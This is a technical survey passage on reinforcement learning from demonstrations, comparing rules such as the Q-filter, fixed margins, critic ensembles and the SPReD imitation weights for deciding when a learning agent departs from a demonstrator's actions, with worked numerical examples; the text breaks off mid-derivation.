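# Uncertainty-Aware Criteria for Departing from Demonstrated Actions

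## The choice between copying a demonstrator and departing from it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Learning from nothing is slow, so researchers often give the agent a demonstrator, a source of example actions, which may be a fixed dataset, a controller that the agent can query, or a person. The agent can then copy the demonstrator or act on its own estimates of what each action is worth. Copying holds the agent to roughly the demonstrator's level. If the agent acts on its own estimates, it can perform better than the demonstrator, but it can also perform much worse, because it learns those estimates from limited data and they are often wrong.

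Simulated robot tasks show the value of both using demonstrations and departing from them. In *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to stack two blocks. After ten million steps, a standard algorithm without demonstrations succeeded in under 1% of test attempts. On an easier task, pushing an object to a target, the demonstrations succeeded only 20% of the time, and a learner that copied them faithfully would have done no better, but the best learner with access to them reached 98%.

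Zhu and colleagues made their weaker demonstrations by adding noise to a trained policy, but people also give imperfect demonstrations. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight participants supervise a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks and take over when they saw fit, which yielded about 40,000 corrective steps. They then scored the corrections using a separate reference policy and value function trained for each task. The corrections scored worse than both the reference policy's actions and ordinary human demonstrations. The robot's final policy also chose actions that scored at least as high as the human's in the same states. These scores are learned estimates, so they call for some caution. Because both ways of acting succeeded 70 to 80% of the time, Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute the gap largely to people and the robot settling on different solutions,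 such as grasping an object from the left or the right.

### States, rewards, Q-values and critics

At each step the agent observes a state, for instance the position of a robot's gripper and of the block in front of it. Its policy, the rule that maps states to actions, picks an action. The environment returns a number, the reward, and moves to a new state. The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

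G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example of discounting. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a mild reason to reach it sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

The Q-value Q(s, *a*) is the expected return from taking action *a* in state s and following a given policy from then on. Write *d* for the demonstrated action and *a* for the learner's. The quantity that every override rule tries to get at is the gap

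Δ(s) = Q(s, *a*) − Q(s, *d*),

which is what the agent gains by departing for this one step, if the same policy takes over afterwards in both cases.

The agent estimates Q-values with a learned function called a critic, usually a neural network. Suppose action *a* in state s earned reward r and led to state s′. Training then moves the critic's output for (s, *a*) towards r + γQ(s′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the policy would take next. Because Q(s′, *a*′) is also the critic's estimate, an error in one state spreads to the states that lead to it. If the data contain no instance of *a* in or near s, no training step ever corrects Q(s, *a*) directly. The critic still outputs a value for that pair, with no indication that it is a guess.

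### Chance in the world and lack of data

A Q-value can be uncertain because of chance, which is called aleatoric uncertainty, or because of a lack of knowledge, which is called epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure about both, but only the word can be looked up. The two kinds of uncertainty can also occur together. For example, a weather forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from little data.

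Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that matters directly for the choice between *a* and *d*, because a Q-value already averages over chance. If *a* pays 0 or 20 on the toss of a fair coin and *d* always pays 9, then Q(s, *a*) = 10 and *a* is the better action. An agent that should be risk-averse needs a different objective. Chance still matters indirectly, because noisy payoffs take more trials to average out. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also note that the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty may not matter for an agent that must decide now, whatever it knows. The distinction is useful when the agent can refuse or delay. An agent with a demonstrator has a similar option, since it can always fall back on the demonstrated action.

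The common way to measure epistemic uncertainty is a critic ensemble, meaning several critics trained on the same task from different random starting weights, often on different samples of the data. *DISCOVER* (2025), a method for building training curricula, uses six critics, on the grounds that they converge to the same value where they have trained often enough and differ more where they have seen few or no samples. Uncertainty due to chance has to be measured separately. In *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025), each member of the ensemble predicts a whole distribution of returns. The method treats disagreement between members as epistemic uncertainty, which learning can reduce, and the variance of the averaged distribution as aleatoric uncertainty, which learning cannot reduce.

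Ensemble disagreement reflects more than lack of data. According to *BCPPO* (2026), a method for safe reinforcement learning, disagreement reflects sensitivity to the training data and to the optimisation of the critics, and it does not prove an action unsafe. When several agents learn together, each one's random behaviour becomes noise for the others, and *Ensemble-MIX* (2025) acknowledges that ensemble spread in that setting mixes uncertainty from lack of data with uncertainty from randomness.

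*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example in which more data of the same kind does not reduce epistemic uncertainty, even though epistemic uncertainty is supposed to be the part that more data removes. All the training data come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips, while the label in a different region depends on a hidden bit. No amount of data from the first region reveals the bit, but a single observation from the second reveals it completely. Similarly, if a demonstrator always takes *d* in some state, a million more demonstrations may leave the value of another action *a* as uncertain as before, whereas one trial of *a* could settle it.

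Young also proves that ensemble disagreement can shrink to zero while the true uncertainty stays the same, and that under another training regime the disagreement equals leftover noise from the random starting weights, at a scale set by a training parameter. In Young's experiments, the ensemble's estimate fell by three orders of magnitude while the true uncertainty did not change. These results concern supervised prediction, and a critic whose training targets change with its own estimates fits neither regime exactly. They are still a good reason not to treat agreement among five critics as five independent pieces of evidence.

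### Where an override happens

An override is any departure from the demonstrated action in favour of the learner's own. It can happen in the training loss, during action selection, or at deployment.

In the training loss, the agent holds a store of demonstrated state-action pairs and decides how hard to imitate each one. Zhu and colleagues adjust the policy with two terms. One raises the critics' value of the policy's own action. The other is behaviour cloning, a penalty on the distance between the policy's action and the demonstrated one:

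p(s, *d*) · ‖π(s) − *d*‖²

Here π(s) is the policy's action and p is a weight between 0 and 1. At p = 1 the demonstration has its full influence on the policy, and at p = 0 only the critics' value estimates affect it. An override can therefore be partial, whereas the Q-filter, an older rule, allows only weights of 0 or 1. Choosing a weight does not immediately execute an action, and the effect of a bad weight builds up over many small updates.

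In action selection, the demonstrator and the learner each propose an action for the current state, and a rule picks which one the agent carries out. Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, study this with hand-tuned controllers, including a feedback law that regulates a simulated glass furnace. They describe such controllers as competent but suboptimal, partly because engineers tune them on a simplified model of the plant. A mentor is a demonstrator that the agent can ask to act on its behalf during a run. When the rule overrides the demonstrator, the agent immediately collects the reward of the learner's action, good or bad, and gains a data point about that action that no demonstration would have supplied.

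At deployment the choice is between whole policies. An operator has a controller in service and a newly trained policy that might replace it, and what matters is the expected return of each over complete runs. A new policy can be worse than the old one in some states and still win overall. Berthelot and colleagues score finished policies in a way that suits this question:

(J − J_exp) / (J_ref − J_exp)

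The score compares the policy's return, J, with the controller's return, J_exp, and the highest return the task physically allows, J_ref. A score of 0 matches the controller, 1 reaches the physical limit, and a negative score means the replacement made things worse. The controller is therefore the baseline the learner should beat. But these scores are calculated after training, from 50 to 100 simulated training runs per method. The operator of a real furnace has to judge a policy before switching to it, using whatever data the old controller left, which is a much harder estimation problem.

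### Two errors and a default

A rule for departing from the demonstrator can make two kinds of mistake. In a wrongful override, the agent takes *a* when it is actually worse than the demonstrated action *d* (Δ < 0). In a missed improvement, the agent stays with *d* when *a* is actually better (Δ > 0). The loss from either mistake is the size of the gap, |Δ|. Requiring stronger evidence before departing reduces wrongful overrides but increases missed improvements, and for a fixed amount of data no threshold eliminates both.

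The two errors also differ in how easily an agent can correct them. An agent that wrongly takes *a* while still learning observes the poor result and can correct its critic, but one that wrongly keeps *d* never observes what *a* would have earned, so the mistake can last indefinitely. This favors some boldness in a simulator, where a failed attempt uses a little computing time, but much less in a plant or a car, where the first bad result may be an accident.

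Since evidence is often thin, a great deal depends on the default, the action a rule falls back on when the evidence does not settle the matter. Compare two rules that sound like paraphrases of each other:

- Depart only if the learner's action is shown to be better.
- Imitate only if the demonstration is shown to be better.

The "depart only if" and "imitate only if" rules agree almost everywhere when data is plentiful. With no data, there is no evidence that either the demonstrator's action or the agent's own is better. Under the "depart only if" rule, the agent then copies the demonstrator in every state and inherits all of its skill and faults. Under the "imitate only if" rule, the agent follows its own policy, which is close to arbitrary at the start of training. Both rules can require the same strength of evidence, and they differ only in whether departing or imitating requires it.

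Published methods differ on how much to imitate the demonstrator when the critics are uncertain, sometimes within one paper. Zhu and colleagues propose two formulas for the imitation weight p. As the critics' uncertainty grows without limit, p approaches 0.5 under one formula, so imitation keeps half its full weight, and 0 under the other, so imitation stops. They describe the weights as "becoming conservative under high uncertainty". That is fair if the default is not to imitate, but hardly so if the default is to follow the demonstrator, because a weight of 0 leaves the policy to the same critics whose scores are in doubt.

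### Five critics, two states

In an invented example, an ensemble of five critics scores the demonstrated action *d* and the learner's action *a* in two states, A and B. The last two rows give the mean and sample standard deviation of each column.

| Critic | A: *d* | A: *a* | A: gap | B: *d* | B: *a* | B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | +1 | 6 | 7.2 | +1.2 |
| 2 | 9 | 10.5 | +1.5 | 8 | 8.8 | +0.8 |
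| 3 | 11 | 11.5 | +0.5 | 10 | 11 | +1 |
| 4 | 10 | 14 | +4 | 12 | 13.2 | +1.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | −2 | 14 | 14.8 | +0.8 |
| Mean | 10 | 11 | +1 | 10 | 11 | +1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.71 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 3.16 | 3.10 | 0.20 |

In states A and B, *d* averages 10 and *a* averages 11, so a rule that uses only the averages takes *a* in both. But in A, the individual critics' estimates of *a* minus *d* range from −2 to +4. If critic 5 is right, departing is a wrongful override that loses 2; if critic 4 is right, staying is a missed improvement that forgoes 4. In B, every critic estimates that *a* is better by about 1.

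Suppose an action is shown to be better only when all five critics agree that it is. In B, they all favor *a*, so the agent takes it under either default. In A, the critics split four to one, so neither action is shown to be better. The agent then keeps the demonstrated action *d* if it may depart only when *a* is shown to be better, but takes *a* if it must imitate only when *d* is shown to be better. The two defaults therefore lead to opposite actions in A, even with the same scores and standard of proof.

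In state B, the critics' scores for each action vary widely, from 6 to 14 for *d*, but the difference between the two actions' scores hardly varies from critic to critic. This happens when a critic overestimates or underestimates the value of everything that follows from a state, which shifts both scores together. A rule that measures the uncertainty of *d* and *a* separately and then adds the two will rate state B as more uncertain than state A, while a rule that first subtracts the scores within each critic and then measures the spread of the differences will rate state A as more uncertain.

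## Overriding on a single value estimate

In the simplest override rule, the agent compares one estimate of the demonstrated action's value with one estimate of its own action's value and takes the action with the higher estimate. Such a rule is a point-estimate filter because it ignores the uncertainty in both estimates. The best-known example is the Q-filter, which Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*. They trained a simulated robot arm to move and stack blocks using 100 demonstrations per task, which a person recorded in virtual reality. The person sometimes dropped a block, and only 7 of the 100 demonstrations of sliding a puck to a distant target succeeded. A learner that imitated every step would repeat these mistakes, so Nair and colleagues wanted imitation to stop wherever the learner had found a better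 action.

### One update with the Q-filter

The filter is an on-off switch inside the imitation loss:

L_BC = Σᵢ ‖π(sᵢ) − dᵢ‖² · 1[Q(sᵢ, dᵢ) > Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ))]

The sum runs over a batch of demonstrated steps. The bracketed term, the indicator, equals 1 if the critic scores the demonstrated action above the policy's own action in that state, and 0 otherwise. The policy's parameters then move in the direction

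λ₁∇J − λ₂∇L_BC

where ∇J is the direction that raises the critic's value of the policy's own actions, and λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights. With the settings of Nair and colleagues, one update goes as follows.

1. The algorithm draws 1,024 steps from the agent's own experience and 128 from the demonstrations.
2. It trains the critic on all of them, with a discount factor of 0.98.
3. In each of the 128 demonstrated states, the policy proposes an action and the critic scores both candidates. If *d* scores 10.2 and the policy's action 9.9, the imitation term for that state stays. If the scores are the other way round, it drops out.
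4. The policy takes one step in the combined direction, with λ₁ = 0.001 and λ₂ = 1/128.

Because λ₂ stays fixed, the total pull towards the demonstrator weakens as the filter removes more terms. Nair and colleagues wanted this because imitation then fades as the policy improves, without a preset schedule. A tiny difference in scores has the same effect as a huge one, so the filter acts even when the evidence is weak. At the first update the critic is untrained and the comparison carries no information, yet it still switches imitation on or off at full strength.

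In one baseline, Nair and colleagues pretrained a policy by imitation and then trained it further with ordinary reinforcement learning. The critic was still untrained, and its updates destroyed the pretrained policy in the first round of training. When the task was to stack three blocks, a learner with the Q-filter learned faster over five runs than one that imitated every demonstrated action. With four to six blocks, the results were mixed, and those comparisons rest on one or two runs each. They attribute the mixed results to the more informative reward used in the longer tasks, which made faults in the demonstrations less harmful.

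### How often the comparison errs

Suppose the demonstrated action *d* is truly worth 10 and the learner's action *a* is worth 9.5, and the critic's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for *a* minus the estimate for *d* then has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The learner departs whenever this difference is positive. Zero is 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, so this happens 36% of the time. If all 128 demonstrated actions in a batch were better than the learner's by this much, the filter would drop about 46 of them.

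In general, for a true gap Δ, an error of standard deviation σ on each estimate, and a rule that departs only if the estimated gap exceeds m,

P(depart) = Φ((Δ − m) / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The Q-filter is the case m = 0.

The 36% assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent and centred on zero. Both assumptions are wrong, and they distort the figure in opposite directions. Part of the error may shift both scores together, as in state B of the earlier example, and that part cancels when the scores are compared. But the error on the learner's action is usually not centred on zero. The critic trains directly on what happened after *d*, but it may never have seen *a* in that state. The ∇J term also moves the policy towards actions the critic scores highly, including those it overestimates. This makes wrongful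 overrides more likely than independent errors would.

Whether a critic's error is large depends on the size of the gap between the actions' values. In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) score each state of a robot task by how much a small, deliberately harmful change to the action would raise the estimated risk of failure. The score is the difference between a critic's values for two nearby actions, so it has the same weakness as an override rule. The researchers added independent noise to every value the critic returned. When the noise was only 1% of the spread of values across states, the spread of the scores was 1.2 to 5.5 times the noise in them, depending on the task. At a ratio of 1.2, a gap equal to the scores' standard deviation gets the wrong sign about 12% of the time. So a critic whose errors look negligible next to its values can still misrank two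 actions fairly often. The action changes in these tests were very small, and a learner that acts quite differently from the demonstrator will often face larger gaps.

Ciftci and colleagues also tried a critic saved halfway through training. On three of four tasks, its scores were no better than random choice at identifying the states where a disturbance does the most harm.

The Q-filter shows the same weakness when compared with other rules. In *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), every variant with a Q-filter did worse than a method that moved smoothly from imitation to reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to abrupt switching and to the critic's early errors, which weakened the demonstrator's guidance just when the learner needed it. Zhu and colleagues gave learners 100 demonstrations, of which 99 were random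 movements. The Q-filter did worse than a standard algorithm with no demonstrations, because the critic kept scoring some of the random actions above the policy's own and the learner imitated them at full weight. The Q-filter also failed to learn a pushing task when the critic received a tenth of the failure signals as successes.

### Requiring a fixed margin

An obvious repair is to depart only if the estimated gap exceeds some constant. With the same error of 1 on each estimate, the chance that the learner departs is:

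| True gap Δ | No margin | Margin of 1 | Margin of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 8% | 2% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 36% | 14% | 4% |
| +1 | 76% | 50% | 24% |
| +3 | 98% | 92% | 76% |

A margin of 2 cuts the wrongful overrides in the earlier example from 36% to about 4%. But an action that is truly better by 1 passes only 24% of the time, compared with 76% without a margin.

The average loss is the error rate times the size of the gap. The margin lowers this loss from 0.18 to 0.02 when the demonstrator is better by 0.5, but raises it from 0.24 to 0.76 when the learner is better by 1. If these are the only two situations, the margin is worth using only if the demonstrator is better more than three times as often as the learner, or if a wrongful override does more than three times the harm measured by the lost reward. The second condition could easily hold for a robot near people, but probably doesn't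 in a simulator.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) used a margin in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, where a robot decides at the start of each attempt whether to call a human operator or act alone. Their margin is a fraction ε of the estimated value. Imitation continues as long as

Q(s, *d*) > Q(s, π(s)) − ε|Q(s, π(s))|

with ε = 0.02 in simulation and 0.1 on a real robot. For a Q-value of 10, these are margins of 0.2 and 1. In a simulated block-pushing task with 120 human demonstrations, they compared ε = 0.02 with ε = 0 over five runs. Without the margin, the filter removed most of the demonstrations from the imitation loss and the policy learned more slowly. That such a small margin made a difference suggests that many of the estimated gaps were themselves within 2% of the value. Rigter and colleagues suggest starting with a large ε and shrinking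 it as training goes on, but they did not test this.

Unlike a constant margin, a fractional margin still works if someone multiplies all the rewards by ten, but it depends on where the rewards have their zero. Rigter and colleagues paid a large reward at the goal and little or nothing before it, so the values and the margin grow as the robot nears the goal. Nair and colleagues gave −1 for every step until the block was in place. A state ten steps from success is then worth about −9 and a state two steps away about −2, so the same ε would give a margin that shrinks towards the goal, even though the task and the evidence are the same in both cases.

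A constant margin doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't change with the evidence. In states A and B of the earlier example, the average estimated gap is the same, +1, so any margin below 1 lets the learner depart in both states, and any margin above 1 keeps it with the demonstrator in both. No constant margin lets the learner depart in B, where the critics agree, and stay with the demonstrator in A, where they don't.

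### The case for staying simple

Not everyone who knows about these errors wants a more cautious comparison. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, take the higher-scoring action outright and explicitly reject thresholds. Their setting is a real robot that learns while a person watches and sometimes takes over. A store of past steps holds demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and the person's interventions, without labels to tell them apart. For each sampled state, the method compares the stored action with the policy's current one and trains the policy to imitate whichever scores higher. (IBRL applies the same higher-score rule to the choice of which action to carry out.)

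Wang and Wang object that softer targets keep pulling the policy towards old actions even after it outperforms them. The robot then trains towards actions it would no longer take and is poorly prepared for the situations it meets. A fixed margin has the same effect when the policy's improvement is smaller than the margin. In the table above, with a margin of 2, a policy that is better by 1 would still imitate the weaker action 76% of the time.

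They focus on the value estimates instead. They use a Monte Carlo critic, which is trained to predict the return that followed in the recorded attempt, whereas the usual critic's training target includes its own next estimate. Their critic scores a chunk, a short run of consecutive actions, instead of a single action. For the comparison, they recommend the mean of several such critics, which reduces noise in the ranking. When a person steps in and the attempt succeeds, the critic learns the value of the person's actions directly from the recorded return.

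Wang and Wang acknowledge that recorded returns typically vary more than the usual targets, and that noisy early estimates can still lead to choosing the worse action. Another problem is that, by definition, if the robot fumbles and a person then rescues the attempt, the fumbled action receives the return of the rescue, reduced only by discounting.

Their policy update also removes one source of error in the Q-filter, the ∇J term that can push the policy towards untried actions the critic happens to overrate. When the policy's action has the higher estimated value, the training target is the policy's own output, so the policy barely changes. New behaviour has to come from exploration or from the person, and the policy adopts it only after the robot has carried it out and its result is in the store. A wrong comparison therefore does less damage than in the Q-filter, which may partly explain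 why the simple rule works.

The main result comes from a real robot arm that picks up a USB plug and inserts it into a computer's port. Starting from 20 demonstrations, the best variant reached 99% success after 30 minutes of training. HIL-SERL, an earlier method for the same setting that uses a standard critic, reached 100% after about 5 hours. A version that acted one step at a time instead of in chunks reached 96% in about an hour, so chunks account for only part of the speed. In two simulated assembly tasks, the best variant reached 99% in 0.32 and 0.38 hours, while HIL-SERL reached 100% in 3.2 and 3.9 hours.

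These are large differences, but they rest on one real task and two simulated ones, and Wang and Wang don't report the number of random seeds. Each figure comes from a method's best checkpoint, which tends to favour every method. They also timed every method except HIL-SERL from its first saved checkpoint, which makes HIL-SERL look somewhat slower by comparison. One rival method, E2HiL, has exactly the same step count and training time in both simulated tasks (46,000 steps and 2.36 hours), with 90% success on one and 10% on the other. Wang and Wang plan, but do not report, experiments that would separate the critic's contribution from the comparison rule's, including one that compares a single critic with the mean of several. The results therefore support the combination of critic, chunks and hard choice as a whole, but they don't show that a margin or an uncertainty estimate would have made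 it worse.

### Better estimates or a more cautious comparison

By the formula for P(depart), the chance of a wrongful override falls as the margin m grows or as σ shrinks, so good value estimates can partly replace caution. In the example with a true gap of −0.5, a margin of 2 lowers that chance to 4%. Cutting the error on each estimate from 1 to 0.2 does the same with no margin, and an action that is truly better by 1 then passes almost every time, compared with 24% of the time under the margin of 2. Better estimates, where available, are therefore preferable to a larger margin, because they reduce both wrongful and missed overrides, while a larger margin reduces wrongful overrides but increases missed ones.

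Averaging several critics reduces the error in the value estimate, but reducing it to 0.2 would take 25 critics with independent errors. Ten such critics would bring wrongful overrides down to 13%. Critics that learn from the same data don't make independent errors, however, and if half of the error variance is common to all ten, the rate falls only to 32%. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on a pick-and-place task, replacing one critic with the mean of ten raised the Q-filter's success rate after a million steps from 61% to 69%. In the same experiments, a rule that weighted imitation by uncertainty reached 78% with only two critics.

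Averaging also does not reduce systematic error. Suppose every critic overrates the learner's action by 2 because none has seen it tried. With a random error of 1 on each estimate, the learner then departs wrongly 86% of the time. With that error cut to 0.2, it departs wrongly almost every time, because the estimates now cluster tightly around the wrong value. A margin of 2 cancels the overestimate and brings the rate back to 36%, and combining it with the smaller error brings the rate to 4%. But a constant margin of 2 is the right size only where the overestimate is also 2. Where the critics have seen both actions many times, there may be no overestimate, and the margin then blocks most improvements smaller than 2.

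## Critic ensembles: turning disagreement into confidence

To fit the margin to the evidence in each state, an agent needs a measure of how wrong its value estimate could be for a given state and action. The usual measure is disagreement within a critic ensemble, and its usefulness depends on how the critics are trained.

### How an ensemble trains and why its members differ

An ensemble trains in much the same way as a single critic:

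1. Each critic starts from its own random weights.
2. The algorithm draws recorded steps, either one batch for all critics or a separate batch for each.
3. For each step, the algorithm computes either one training target for all critics or a separate target for each.
4. Each critic moves its output for the recorded state and action towards its target, and the cycle repeats.

The mean of the critics' outputs then serves as the value estimate, and their standard deviation as its uncertainty.

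The critics in an ensemble often differ only in their starting weights. *Distributional Actor-Critic Ensemble for Uncertainty-Aware Continuous Control* (Kanazawa, Wang and Gupta, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which networks trained on the same data from independent starting weights were diverse enough to be useful. Zhu and colleagues give all ten of their critics the same batch, because separate batches would take more memory and stop the critics from running in parallel.

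Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, work out what training leaves of the starting weights, using the theory of infinitely wide networks. In the simplest case, a critic trains on a single state-action pair x₁ until its output equals the target y. Its output for any other pair x is then

Q(x) = Q₀(x) + c · (y − Q₀(x₁))

where Q₀ is the critic's output before training and c is the similarity between x and x₁ under the network's architecture. All the critics have the same c and, in this case, the same y, so they differ only in the leftover Q₀(x) − c · Q₀(x₁). For the trained pair itself c is 1 and the leftover vanishes. For a pair with no similarity to the training data c is 0, and each critic still returns its random starting output.

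Disagreement among critics can mark a state-action pair as unfamiliar, but its size is partly arbitrary. Drawing the critics' initial weights with a larger variance produces more disagreement about unfamiliar pairs, even with the same evidence. Kanazawa and colleagues call this variance an important setting of their method. Any rule that divides by the ensemble's spread depends on such choices, so its output is not necessarily calibrated. When a calibrated rule gives the learner's action a 70% chance of being better than the demonstrator's, that action should be better in about 70% of such cases. Researchers could check calibration in a simulator by returning to the same state many times and playing out both actions.

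### Agreement on a wrong value

Disagreement among critics cannot reveal an error they all share. Suppose every critic trains towards the same target, and the target uses a value of 12 for the next state when the true value is 8. With a discount factor of 0.98 and no immediate reward, all the critics settle near 11.8 instead of 7.8, so they agree closely even though each is too high by about 4.

Critics can also extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) gives an example with two states and two actions, where only the first action in the first state earns a reward. The data contain the best behaviour, which is to take the first action in the first state and the second action in the second state. The paper applies an older method that estimates values by averaging over similar recorded cases. Because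 the method has only one example of each action, it gives the first action the same value in both states. With a discount factor of 0.9, that value is 5.3, against 4.7 for the second action, so the agent takes the first action in both states. The method has no random starting weights, so every copy in an ensemble would make the same mistake.

Neural networks did no better in their experiments with a simulated one-legged hopping robot. A standard algorithm trained on a million recorded steps of an expert quickly learned to take actions unlike the expert's. Its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn the task. Because the dataset was fixed, the agent could not try the overrated actions and correct its estimates.

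In an appendix, Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether an ensemble could keep the policy close to the expert in this setting. They trained ensembles of 4 and 10 critics, each critic on separate batches, and then trained the policy only to choose the actions on which the critics disagreed least. If disagreement had been a perfect measure of uncertainty, this policy would have copied the expert. Neither ensemble kept the policy to the expert's actions, and both performed worse than the paper's main method, BCQ, which chooses only among actions that resemble the recorded ones. However, the ensembles stabilised the value estimates, and the larger one measured uncertainty more accurately.

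This test was severe because the policy searched the whole range of actions for the least disagreement, so a region where the critics happened to agree was enough to mislead it. An override rule compares only two given actions, which makes it less likely to run into such a region. But the learner's action usually comes from a policy that has searched for high critic scores, so the rule can still be misled.

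### Shared and separate training targets

Three years after that test, Ghasemipour and colleagues found a flaw in the way many ensemble methods trained their critics. These methods trained every critic towards a single cautious target, such as the lowest of the critics' estimates or their mean minus their standard deviation. This can make the final estimates too high, although the target was meant to keep them cautious.

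Subtracting the critics' standard deviation from value estimates can raise some of those estimates, as an example with a discount factor of 0.5 shows. The critics' standard deviation is 2 for one state-action pair, P, and 1 for another, R. The value of P enters the training target of a recorded step, so subtracting P's standard deviation lowers that target by 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the network has a similarity of −1.8 between this step and R, lowering the output for the step by 1 raises the output for R by 1.8. After R's own standard deviation of 1 is subtracted, the estimate for R is still 0.8 higher than it would be without any subtraction.

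With separate targets, each critic learns from its own estimate of the next state's value, and the algorithm applies caution only at the end, by subtracting the standard deviation of the critics' estimates from their mean. In the same example, the algorithm would subtract about 2.1 from R's mean if the critics' starting outputs for P and R were uncorrelated, because uncertainty about P now adds to uncertainty about R.

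To show that the problem does not depend on infinite width, Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with simple linear critics on small random datasets. They kept only the runs in which training was sure to be stable, and in 221 of those the shared cautious target produced a bonus instead of a penalty. The states and rewards were pure noise, so this shows that the failure is easy to produce but not how often it happens in real tasks.

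Their own method, MSG, trains each critic with a separate target and then trains the policy on a lower confidence bound, here the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. They report that it beat heavily tuned methods by a wide margin on difficult maze tasks with fixed datasets, and that substitutes requiring less computation than fully separate networks did not match it. The 2019 result therefore doesn't settle whether ensembles are a useful source of caution. High benchmark scores don't establish calibration, though, because a policy can do well with uncertainty estimates of the wrong size if they rank most actions correctly. Young's finding that ensemble disagreement can vanish while the true uncertainty stays the same is a reason to check calibration directly.

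### From disagreement to an imitation weight

SPReD, Zhu and colleagues' method, uses an ensemble to set the imitation weight p for each demonstration. It otherwise keeps the Q-filter's structure and most of its settings.

1. The algorithm draws steps from the agent's own experience and from the demonstrations, in the same numbers as the Q-filter.
2. It picks two of the ten critics at random, takes the lower of their estimates for the next state, and trains all ten critics towards that one target.
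3. After every second critic update, all ten critics score the demonstrated action and the policy's own action in each demonstrated state.
4. The algorithm turns the two sets of ten scores into a weight p for each state and updates the policy.

The policy's parameters move to reduce the actor loss

L = −λ₁ · mean[Q̄(s, π(s))] + λ₂ · mean[p · ‖π(s) − *d*‖²]

where Q̄ is the average score of the ten critics. The first mean runs over the agent's own experience and the second over the demonstrations. Uncertainty affects only p, and the first term contains no deduction where the critics disagree.

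The first of the two formulas for p, SPReD-P, estimates the probability that the demonstrated action is better:

p = Φ( (Q̄(s, *d*) − Q̄(s, π(s))) / √(σ_d² + σ_π²) )

Here σ_d and σ_π are the standard deviations of the critics' scores for the two actions, and Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The formula treats the true values of the two actions as independent and normally distributed, each around the ensemble's mean score for that action.

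The second formula, SPReD-E, depends on the size of the demonstrator's lead, A = Q̄(s, *d*) − Q̄(s, π(s)), relative to a scale β:

p = e^(A/β) − 1, cut off below 0 and above 1

β = α · (IQR_d + IQR_π) / 2

IQR_d and IQR_π are the interquartile ranges of the two sets of scores, the distance from the 25th to the 75th percentile. Zhu and colleagues chose this measure because outlying critics hardly affect it, and they set α = 10. The weight is 0 whenever the learner's action has the higher mean. It reaches 1 only when the demonstrated action's mean is higher by ln 2 × β, which is 6.9 times the average interquartile range, or more than nine standard deviations for normally distributed scores. When the difference is one interquartile range, the weight is about 0.11. Imitation under SPReD-E is therefore usually weak, even when the evidence clearly favours the demonstrator.

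When the critics are very uncertain, the SPReD-P weight tends to 0.5 and the SPReD-E weight tends to 0. Neither formula falls back fully on the demonstrator, which would require a weight of 1. For a demonstrated state that counts equally in both terms of the loss, the terms balance when the policy's action is 0.064 · g / p away from the demonstrated one, where g is the slope of the average critic score and p is the weight. A weight of 0.5 therefore lets the policy settle twice as far from the demonstrated action as a weight of 1 would.

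Of the two defaults described earlier, SPReD-E uses the one that imitates only if the demonstration looks better. SPReD-P falls between the two. Neither method uses the other default, which departs from the demonstration only if the learner's action is shown to be better. A user who trusts the demonstrator more than an untrained critic, as a plant operator might, would probably want the imitation weight to start near 1.

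The proof for the limit of perfect certainty also uses a slightly different algorithm from the experiments. In it, Zhu and colleagues define β by the interquartile range of both actions' pooled scores. With α = 10, the weight for a demonstration that is certainly better then tends to e^0.1 − 1, or about 0.11, whereas it tends to 1 with the averaged ranges used in the experiments.

### The weights in states A and B

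The table shows the imitation weights for the earlier example with five critics, where *a* leads *d* by 1 on average in both states. The third row applies the SPReD-P formula to the spread of the gaps within each critic, which is not what Zhu and colleagues do.

| Weight on imitating *d* | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Q-filter on the ensemble mean | 0 | 0 |
| SPReD-P | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| SPReD-P with paired gaps | 0.32 | about 0 |
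| SPReD-E | 0 | 0 |

In both states, the mean score for *d* is 1 lower than that for *a*. In state A, the scores for *d* have a variance of 0.5 and those for *a* a variance of 4.6, so p = Φ(−1 / 2.26) = 0.33. In state B, the variances are 10 and 9.6, so p = Φ(−1 / 4.43) = 0.41. SPReD-P therefore imitates the demonstrator more in B, even though all five critics favour *a* there and disagree in A.

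The assumption of independence causes this. The variance of a difference is

Var(*a* − *d*) = Var(*a*) + Var(*d*) − 2 Cov(*a*, *d*)

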